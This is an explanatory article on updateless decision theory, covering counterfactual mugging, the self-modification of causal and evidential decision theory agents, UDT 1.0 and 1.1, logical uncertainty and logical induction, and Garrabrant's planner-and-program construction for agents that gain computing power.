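# Updateless decision theory under logical uncertainty, and whether agents that gain computing power stay reflectively stable

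## Why an agent might want to change how it decides

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of proposals about how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced it in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, and most later work on it has appeared in forum posts and technical notes. An ordinary agent revises its beliefs as it learns and takes whichever act then looks best. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned which situation it is in, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. UDT addresses a problem in older theories of choice. An agent that follows one of those theories can often foresee situations in which its way of deciding will serve it badly, and it would change how it decides if it could. AI researchers took up the problem because a program may one day be able to rewrite itself.

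### Expected value, priors and policies

A decision problem consists of options, states the world might be in, and a number for how much the agent values each option in each state. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) gives the example of a patient who has one of two illnesses and must pick one of two medicines. Medicine 1 is worth 9 to the patient under Illness 1 and 3 under Illness 2. Medicine 2 is worth 0 under Illness 1 and 10 under Illness 2. The patient thinks Illness 1 is 40% likely. An option's expected value is the sum of its values in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. Medicine 1 has an expected value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and Medicine 2 has an expected value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the patient should take Medicine 2.

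The 40% and 60% are the patient's prior, the probabilities an agent holds before the observations in question. Updating means revising them in light of evidence. If a test raised the probability of Illness 1 to 80%, Medicine 1 would be worth 7.8 and Medicine 2 would be worth 2, so the patient should switch to Medicine 1. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does after each thing it might observe, such as "Medicine 1 if the test shows Illness 1, otherwise Medicine 2". With a perfectly accurate test, that policy has an expected value under the prior of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6, while the best available without the test is 6.

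The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected value and updates in the standard way will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. In problems like the patient's, fixing the whole policy beforehand leads to the same acts as waiting for the result and then picking a medicine.

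Theorists disagree about how an agent should work out what to expect from an act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent weighs what the act would cause, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), it weighs what the act is evidence for. The two theories lead to different choices in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes a variant in which two bank robbers each get two years in prison if both stay silent and eleven if both inform on each other. If only one informs, that robber gets one year and the partner gets twelve. Suppose the partner is an exact copy of the agent. A CDT agent informs, because informing takes a year off its own sentence whatever the copy does. An EDT agent stays silent, because its silence is strong evidence that the copy is staying silent too.

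### Counterfactual mugging

CDT and EDT agents both run into trouble in a thought experiment from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. An honest and very accurate predictor, whom the literature calls Omega, tosses a fair coin. After one result Omega asks the agent for $10. After the other Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 had the coin landed the other way. The agent believes all this, and the two will never meet again. (Nesov's own sums were $100 and $10,000.)

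| Policy | Coin wins | Coin loses | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$100 | −$10 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. But if the coin lands on the losing side and Omega asks for $10, an agent that updates on the result gives the winning branch a probability of zero. Paying would cost the agent $10 and bring in nothing, so it refuses. Omega foresees this refusal, so the same agent gets nothing when the coin lands on the winning side.

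Seeing the coin has therefore cost the agent $45 in expectation. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies when an option's value depends only on the option and the state of the world. In the mugging, what the agent receives after a winning toss also depends on what it would have done after a losing one, so choosing a policy before the toss is no longer equivalent to choosing an act after it.

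People disagree about whether a rational agent should pay, and Nesov ended the post with that question. The case for paying also depends on the agent's prior. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagined a rival predictor, "No-mega", who rewards exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If No-mega's reward is also $100, and p is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, then paying is the better policy only when 45(1 − p) exceeds 100p, that is, when p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

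The same structure can arise without Omega if an agent faces an opponent who is good at reasoning about her. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a card, which is High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. (A separate penalty makes it best for Bob to state his honest belief.) Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob's probability drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, her silence reveals every High card, and she loses a dollar each time she draws one. She then loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice would therefore like to commit to secrecy before the deal, but once she holds a Low card, she would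 like to be free of that commitment.

### Agents that would bind themselves

When Omega asks for the money, CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Asked earlier, they may answer differently. An EDT agent that can bind itself before the toss will do so, since it treats its own commitment as evidence about Omega's prediction and expects to gain $45. For a CDT agent the timing matters. If the offer comes before Omega has examined the agent, then binding itself will cause Omega to predict payment, and the agent accepts. If Omega has already made its examination, the binding can no longer affect the prediction. It would then cost an average of $5 and cause no benefit, so a CDT agent declines even though the coin is still in the air. (These verdicts assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is itself a simulation inside Omega's calculation. An agent that takes this possibility seriously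 may pay without any binding.)

Writers call the agent that a user of decision procedure X would rewrite itself into "son of X". If son of CDT made good decisions, CDT's flaws would hardly matter, because an agent with access to its own code would repair them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines this possibility with a CDT agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copy is made, the agent sees that rewriting itself to cooperate will make the copy cooperate too, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, because the two copies no longer affect each other causally and a CDT agent gives no weight to the fact that if one rewrites itself, the other will too.

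*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the general point that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. The agent that results from this rewrite, Son of CDT, is rather odd. It would cooperate with copies made after the rewrite and betray copies made before it, solely because of when they were made.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it counts against a theory of rational choice if an agent who follows it would want to rewrite itself. They find it strange that the correct theory should be one whose textbooks people would hide from their loved ones. A well-known example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), supports the other side. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes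 him briefly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to flee before the police arrive. Taking the drug was sensible, but nobody would conclude that the man reasons correctly while under its influence. A defender of CDT can likewise say that Omega happens to reward a certain kind of irrationality.

This disagreement is about what a theory of rationality is for, and examples alone seem unlikely to settle it. It matters less for predicting what a self-rewriting agent will become, because on either view the man takes the drug and a CDT agent with access to its own code rewrites itself.

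### Dynamic consistency, self-recommendation and reflective stability

Dynamic consistency, self-recommendation, and reflective stability are easy to confuse. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plans it makes. A decision theory is self-recommending if an agent that uses it to compare decision theories finds it permissible. An agent is reflectively stable if it does not prefer to replace its own way of deciding when given the means to do so. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, treat "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending" as the same defect.

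Homer's story of Ulysses, a standard example in the literature on choice over time, illustrates the difference between dynamic consistency and reflective stability. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island forever. A naive chooser plans to sail past unrestrained, and then stays. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will later do, treats that as fixed, and picks the best remaining option, which here is to have the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser sails unrestrained and keeps to the plan. Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences.

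Now suppose Omega announces its game a day in advance, before it examines the agent, so that all three kinds of chooser can plan for it.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act when asked | Expected value | Would buy a binding device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 | No, since it wrongly expects to pay anyway |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 | Yes, at any price below $45 |
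| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $45 | No, since it has no need of one |

The sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent because it settles for plans that it will later carry out. But it would still prefer to act differently later, and would give up almost $45 to become an agent that pays. So even if advanced agents are dynamically consistent, it doesn't follow that they will leave their own decision procedures alone.

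Resolute choice removes an agent's wish to change how it decides, but philosophers disagree about whether it is rational. The usual test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a mildly harmful toxin tomorrow afternoon. By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, so drinking the toxin gains nothing. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that an agent who did well to form the plan should go through with it and drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others find that conclusion completely counter-intuitive and count it against the view.

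Resoluteness also isn't enough for Nesov's original problem, in which the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed and so has never made a plan to stick to. UDT requires the agent to do, in Demski and Garrabrant's words, "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", whether or not the earlier self thought about it. Such an agent doesn't need to avoid information. It can look at the coin, and it lets what it sees change its action only where that is better according to its prior, which is not the case in the mugging.

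Pettigrew argues that a decision theory cannot be correct if it fails the test of self-recommendation, because if all its verdicts about what is permissible were true, it would be true that nobody may use it. He shows that the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory passes, while a prominent rival that allows for risk aversion fails. The later *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) again finds that Savage's theory always endorses its own way of picking options.

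Agents who maximise expected value may still have reason to rewrite themselves. In Pettigrew's test, the agent is unsure which decision it will face, and a theory is scored by how much the option it picks is worth in the actual state. The test excludes problems like counterfactual mugging, where a predictor pays out according to what the agent would have picked in another situation, and these are the problems that can give an agent reason to change how it decides. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee stability. A theory that permits every option recommends itself, as Pettigrew points out, but an agent that followed it could replace it at any moment without breaking a rule. Pettigrew also sets aside theories too demanding for the agent to compute, though every real agent faces limits of that kind.

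### Uncertainty about mathematics

So far the agent has been uncertain about a coin. Agents with finite computing power also face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they already know. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces the subject with the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes this digit, but no one can say what it is, so it seems sensible to give each possible digit a probability of one tenth.

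Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent whose beliefs follow it already knows every digit of pi. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) illustrates the problem with a simple bet. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which doesn't help an agent that can't calculate it. A sensible agent would give 0 and 1 equal probability and take the 0.6. Much of the later work on UDT uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities of this kind and improve them as they compute for longer.

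A few months after the original problem, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega calculates the digit and asks for money if it is even. If it is odd, Omega pays out, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this version counterlogical mugging. With the sums used above, an agent that has not yet calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half and values the policy of paying at $45. The digit is 8, so an agent that has calculated it expects only to lose $10 by paying. An agent that foresees this change in itself has the same reason as before to commit to paying before it calculates the digit.

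A coin could have landed the other way, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, so it is unclear what Omega is predicting when it asks how the agent would act if it were. Nesov answered by treating the agent as a program. Omega finds where the program computes whether the digit is even, replaces the result with the opposite one, and runs the rest. Wei Dai objected in the comments that no objective fact settles what a program would do if a mathematical truth were false, so the outcome depends on the details of Omega's code. Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the question were whether zero is even. Nesov replied that knowledge of a remote digit is isolated within a mind and easy to replace, while knowledge that zero is even is used throughout it. Dai accepted that the problem is well defined if Omega works out what the agent would do if merely told that the digit was odd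 or even, since running the program on that input gives a definite answer.

Even in that version, the agent will find it harder to ignore the digit than the coin toss. It can ignore the toss by choosing its policy using the probabilities it held beforehand. But choosing a policy takes computation, and an agent that thinks long enough about which policy is best may work out the digit while doing so.

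## How updateless decision theory chooses, version by version

An updateless agent needs a rule for working out which act its prior favours, and Wei Dai has proposed two. Under the rule now called UDT 1.0, the agent looks for the best response to the observation it has just made. Under UDT 1.1, it looks for the best policy covering every observation it might make, then follows it. UDT 1.1 fixes a coordination failure in UDT 1.0 but requires an enormous amount of computation.

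### UDT 1.0: the best response to one observation

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers an AI whose decision algorithm, S, has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. The choice also affects any program that contains a different subroutine with the same outputs as S, or one whose outputs depend on those of S in some other way. A predictor such as Omega is one example, so the agent's choice also affects what Omega does.

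The agent may not know which program describes its universe. In the simplest case, Dai gives it a list of candidate programs, a probability for each, and a utility function that assigns a number to how much the agent values each way a program might run. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the programs would run if S returned that output on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Since the agent usually can't calculate exactly how the programs would run, Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies probabilities for the ways they might run. He leaves how this intuition could work as an open problem.

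Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, express the rule more compactly:

**UDT 1.0:** π(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π(o) = a]

Here o is the observation, π is the agent's policy, u is utility, and E is the expected value under the prior. The vertical bar means "given that". The agent assumes that its policy gives action a at o, but not that o has happened. An EDT agent assumes both that it has observed o and that it takes action a. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, therefore describes UDT 1.0 as EDT with the observation dropped. The definition works even though it looks circular, with the policy on both sides, because a program can contain a full description of its own code.

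When Omega asks for $10 in counterfactual mugging, a UDT 1.0 agent considers both results of the coin toss. Suppose paying when asked, instead of refusing, raises by d the probability that Omega predicts payment. Paying then gains 0.5 × $100 × d on average and costs 0.5 × $10, so the agent pays whenever d is above 0.1, even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect.

UDT 1.0 still takes evidence into account, even though it leaves out the observation. Dai shows this with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored by a rule that makes honest probabilities the best answer. The agent's response to seeing a red ball on the first draw affects its score only in cases where the first ball is red, and in 4/9 of those cases the second ball is also red. Answering 4/9 therefore has the highest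 expected score under the prior, and an agent that updates would give the same answer. UDT 1.0 and ordinary updating can disagree only when a response also matters in cases without that observation, as in the mugging.

### UDT 1.1: the best policy as a whole

Dai at first took it for granted that the best response to each observation would add up to the best policy. In February 2010 Dai published a counterexample, in a post whose title called the problem a bug. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with two buttons. An agent presses either a red button or a green one. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout:

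| First turn | Second turn | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |
| Red | Red | $5 |

Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent is on its second turn and doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about its first. If its prior gives probability q to pressing green on the first turn, green is now worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below one third. If the prior probability of green is below one third for both turns, the agent presses red both times and gets $5. Changing only one of those choices would reduce the payoff to zero, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single change of choice would improve it.

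The agent might instead reason that because one program makes both choices, pressing green now is evidence that it presses green on the other turn too. If pressing green now would make it more than 50% confident of a match, green is worth more than $5, while red is worth at most $5. Whether a UDT 1.0 agent gets the $10 therefore depends on its prior, and the rule doesn't guarantee a suitable one. The problem also disappears if the experimenter doesn't say which turn it is. The two turns then look identical, so a single response covers both, and the agent presses green.

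In Dai's original example, two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B, and they earn $10 each if their choices differ. The policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" works, and so does its reverse. A copy that thinks only about its own number has no reason to prefer either option. But if both copies first use the same program and tie-breaking rule to choose a policy for both numbers, they will choose the same policy and earn $10 each.

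This is the change that Dai made in UDT 1.1:

**UDT 1.1:** π* = the policy π that maximises E[u | my policy is π]

On observing o, the agent does whatever π* prescribes for o. In the two-button example, it compares the four policies in the table and selects green on both turns. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister compares the two versions. In UDT 1.0, the mathematical intuition estimates what would happen if the agent gave a certain output on a certain input. In UDT 1.1, it estimates what would happen if the agent followed a certain rule for all inputs. The agent searches for the best rule without using its actual input, then looks up the output that rule gives for that input.

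*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces the idea of choosing among whole policies to a 1994 article by David Gauthier and notes that Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010. The paper argues for this approach mainly on the grounds that an agent choosing among policies can always act as an updating agent would, and can also follow the best policy in cases where an updating agent can't.

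### The cost of choosing a whole policy

The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions available at each step and makes one of two observations after each action. Over three steps, there are 7 possible decision points: one at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. A policy specifies an action for each, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies.

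| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, or about 9 × 10^307 |

A computer that checked a billion billion policies per second would need more than 10^282 years to check them all in the ten-step case. A UDT 1.0 agent compares two actions at each of the ten decision points it reaches, for a total of 20 evaluations, though each one may be difficult.

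Ordinary planning problems have just as many policies, but the agent can avoid comparing them all. It can start with the last step, find the best action at each decision point there, and work backwards. Ten steps then take only 1,023 comparisons. This method can fail when a predictor is involved, because the value of an action may then depend on what the agent would have done after different observations.

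No shortcut works for every environment. For any policy, there could be an environment that gives a good outcome to agents with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to all others, even those that differ only at a decision point they never reach. In such an environment, testing a wrong policy only rules out that policy. In the three-step case, an unlucky agent could test 127 policies and find that they all fail. An agent that could read the environment's code might do better, but the winning policy could still be hard to find.

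A related problem is that the prior must contain a vast amount of information about how the world would respond to every policy. To evaluate a policy, the agent needs to know how likely each observation is at each decision point if it follows that policy. When the environment can respond to the whole policy, these probabilities may differ for every policy. Describing one such environment takes 128 × 7 = 896 probabilities if it has three steps, and 1,023 × 2^1023 if it has ten. The prior has to cover many possible environments, each with its own set of probabilities. UDT 1.1 is supposed to choose before the agent has learned anything, but the theory doesn't explain where the information in the prior comes from.

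Progress therefore seems to depend on restricting the environments an agent has to handle, as a later proposal called UDT 1.01 does. Demski and colleagues also think it is unrealistic for a powerful agent to select all its responses in one huge computation, because a real agent has to do some new thinking in new situations. Demski and Garrabrant had argued earlier that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and that an agent needs to be able to think of possibilities its earlier self missed. For these reasons UDT 1.0 remains of interest despite its coordination problem, and *Understanding Trust* contains stability theorems for both versions.

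### Supposing that an algorithm gave a different answer

Both formulas depend on what would happen if the agent had a policy that it may not in fact have. Choosing among policies doesn't settle how to work that out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows this with a blackmail case. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can deploy a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will deploy the virus only if the code shows that the AI would pay.

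Suppose the AI compares whole policies but, like a CDT agent, counts only what a policy causes. The researcher already has the code, so nothing the AI chooses can cause a different prediction. The AI therefore prefers to pay, and the researcher predicts this and releases the virus. To avoid this, the AI has to regard its choice as the output of an algorithm that the researcher is also examining. If the algorithm's output is "refuse", the researcher predicts a refusal and leaves the AI alone. Soares and Fallenstein consider this view of choice the second of the two ideas behind UDT. The first is choosing among policies.

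Functional decision theory (FDT) also has the agent ask what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes FDT as a UDT variant developed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. FDT represents the effects of a decision in a graph similar to those used in causal decision theory, while UDT is closer to evidential decision theory (EDT).

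FDT can also run into the coordination problem of UDT 1.0. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy, in which one player is randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the post, an FDT agent considers only what agents with the same observations would do, and its copy has observed a different role. If the agent therefore treats the copy's choice as fixed, both defect, for an average of −0.5. A UDT 1.1 agent would compare policies covering both roles and cooperate in each, for an average of 3.5.

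Researchers have found it difficult to state precisely what it means for an algorithm to give a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that uses formal proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks through the policies for a proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm selects that policy. It adopts the first policy that has such a proof. In the blackmail case, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to 0, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it refuses. The procedure is only a definition and can't be run, because no computer can determine in general whether a proof exists.

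Even as a definition, the procedure fails for some very simple agents. One example is a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Medium is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output "Medium". In standard logic a false assumption implies anything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then identify Medium as the program's best option. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that this can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it does not select some policy would lead it to select that policy, which is a contradiction.

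The difficulty remains when probabilities replace proofs, because if an agent is certain that it won't choose a policy, the expected value conditional on choosing it is undefined. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) distinguishes a form of UDT that uses conditional probabilities from one that uses logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. It favours conditional probabilities, arguing that they lead to more reliable cooperation between agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. Dai's 2023 list of unsolved problems includes which approach to take and whether either leads to reasonable decisions.

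### Whether a good policy makes each act rational

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it produces are irrational. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

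The updateless case for refusing depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, and the blackmailer approaches exactly the people who seem likely to pay. If one prediction in ten million is wrong, a policy of paying costs about $1 on average and refusing costs about 10 cents. If one in a thousand is wrong, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and an updateless agent would pay. An updateless agent therefore refuses only where people who refuse are almost never ruined. This doesn't answer Schwarz's question, which is about the rare person who refuses and is ruined.

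Soares and Fallenstein would reply that the man's way of deciding determines whether he gets blackmailed, so it is a mistake to treat the threat as given. They compare an updateless agent to one that can't tell whether the threat is real or part of the blackmailer's prediction. They also argue from the viewpoint of an agent's designer, who has to choose its decision rule in advance, using the probabilities available at that time, and would choose one that refuses.

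Schwarz accepts that the designer's question makes sense but doubts that FDT is always the answer. Someone might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents, in which case a designer would do well to avoid FDT. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome depends on an agent's behaviour and not on how it thinks. This assumption seems reasonable when comparing decision theories, but real environments may violate it.

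A designer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. If the man were so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in, refusing would be rational under CDT as well, and blackmailers would avoid him. An agent that cared about its copy would cooperate with it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. He concedes that it would still do badly in some problems with predictors. Pride wouldn't make an agent pay Omega, for example. But he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. How much these failures matter depends on how often agents will face others that can predict them well. A program whose code others can read may face such predictors more often than a human does.

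In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, even though his father made his decision long ago. A man who followed CDT would not have children and would have a much better life.

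Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. A designer has good reason to build an agent that refuses blackmail, but this gives the man facing the blackmailer no new reason to refuse unless he already judges each act by the policy it belongs to.

### Problems that Dai considers unsolved

In 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Several problems on Dai's list concern the theory's assumptions. For instance, UDT assumes that the agent can access its own source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so it can treat the connection between its decisions and those of others as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have no such access, and it is unclear how they should reason about these connections.

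UDT also assumes that the agent has no indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". Suppose someone who cares only about their own money is about to be copied. Beforehand, they might want either copy to give up $10 if that would bring the other copy $11. Afterwards, each copy would rather keep its own $10. This conflict can't arise for a UDT agent, because its utility function ranks the ways whole programs might run, without reference to which copy is "me". But humans seem to have indexical values, and UDT offers no guidance on handling them.

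A similar question arises when an agent doesn't know which of several copies it is, or how many there are. Philosophers usually ask what probabilities it should assign to each possibility. Under UDT, different answers become different preferences, such as how much the agent cares about worlds that contain many copies of it. Dai doubts whether this is right and asks where such preferences would come from.

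Dai also points out that UDT agents can do worse than CDT agents in the same population. Suppose 99% of agents follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, and they meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's type. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The UDT agents cooperate, because their opponent will almost certainly make the same choice, and they average 1.98. The CDT agents defect and average 2.98. Cooperating is still the better policy for the UDT agents under their prior, because they would get only 1 each if they all defected.

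The list also includes logical updatelessness, the attempt to extend UDT to mathematical facts. The prior in both formulas must assign probabilities to these facts as well as to coin tosses, because the agent has to estimate how programs would run. Neither formula specifies how much the agent may calculate before those probabilities are fixed, and Dai writes that it is unclear how to make even the most obvious approach work.

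## Not updating on mathematical facts the agent computes

Hiding a digit of pi from an agent achieves little, because the agent can compute the digit itself, whereas it cannot work out how a coin landed by thinking alone. Scott Garrabrant proposes limiting how much the agent computes before it chooses a policy. The agent then needs sensible probabilities for mathematical facts it has not yet computed, and logical induction is the best-developed account of how to assign them.

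### Probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and revises them day by day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

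Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that sees the prices so far and places orders, and its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's shares under every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

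Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $4.50 at risk. After 1,000 days it is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. A logical inductor has to correct a price like that. It also has to make the prices of related statements consistent. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either of them. If one costs 20 cents and the other 30 cents, a trader can spend $5 on ten shares of each, which together are worth at least $10.

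Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which its traders' buy and sell orders cancel out. It includes more traders over time. To guarantee that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would stop it trading. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither.

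Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns before it sees proofs. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to price them near $1, however long their proofs are. If the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" and about 50% to "the nth digit is odd". Logical induction remains a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way for an agent to form expectations about an opponent's choice while still searching for a proof.

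All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor. There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to become reliable. This is a serious weakness for an updateless agent, which has to rely on early prices.

### A small planner that chooses a program

Garrabrant's construction splits the agent into an early part that plans and a later part that acts:

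1. A planner receives a small, fixed amount of computation, which is the agent's planning budget.
2. Within that budget, the planner estimates how well things would go if the agent later ran each of various programs, and it chooses the best one.
3. The agent acquires more computing power and runs the chosen program.
4. The program may calculate facts that the planner could not, and it may act on them. But those facts enter only as inputs to the program, and the agent never uses them to reconsider which program to run.

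The planner is itself a computation, so it must compute some mathematical facts. The agent as a whole updates on whatever the planner can work out within its budget and is updateless about facts that take more computation. The construction doesn't specify how the planner should estimate a program's value. It could use CDT, EDT or another procedure, and each gives a different updateless agent.

In UDT 1.1, a policy is a table with a response for each observation. Here the observations include the results of computations, so choosing a table is equivalent to choosing a program. A program can implement the table "if the digit is odd, do A; if it is even, do B" by calculating the digit, finding the right row and returning the action. Conversely, the planner can represent any program that returns an action by treating its output as the observation and using the table "whatever the program returns,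 do that". Programs are useful in practice because a short one can represent a table too large for the planner to write out.

The disadvantage is that the planner may have little idea what the program will do. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, argues that this makes it harder to be updateless about mathematics than about observations. In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so its later stages can follow the original policy without thinking. With limited computation, the later stages are smarter than the planner, which has to hand control to something more powerful that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant treats this as the same kind of problem as getting a powerful AI to do what a human wants. An agent that gains computing power and rewrites itself seems to hand over control in the same way.

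### Counterlogical mugging with a small budget and a large one

In counterlogical mugging, Omega asks for $10 if the 10,000th digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega gives $100 to agents that would have paid had it been even. Let p be the planner's probability that the digit is odd, and suppose Omega perfectly predicts who would pay. The program "pay when asked" is worth 100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10 dollars. Refusing is worth nothing, so the planner chooses to pay whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

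Suppose the planner relies on an early stage of a logical inductor, which can't yet calculate the digit but has learned that distant digits are odd about half the time. The planner then values paying at $45 and chooses "pay when asked". When the agent has more computing power, it may well discover that the digit is 8. It still pays the $10, because the chosen program doesn't make payment depend on the digit. If the planner relies on a late stage, it already knows that the digit is even, so it values paying at −$10 and chooses a program that refuses.

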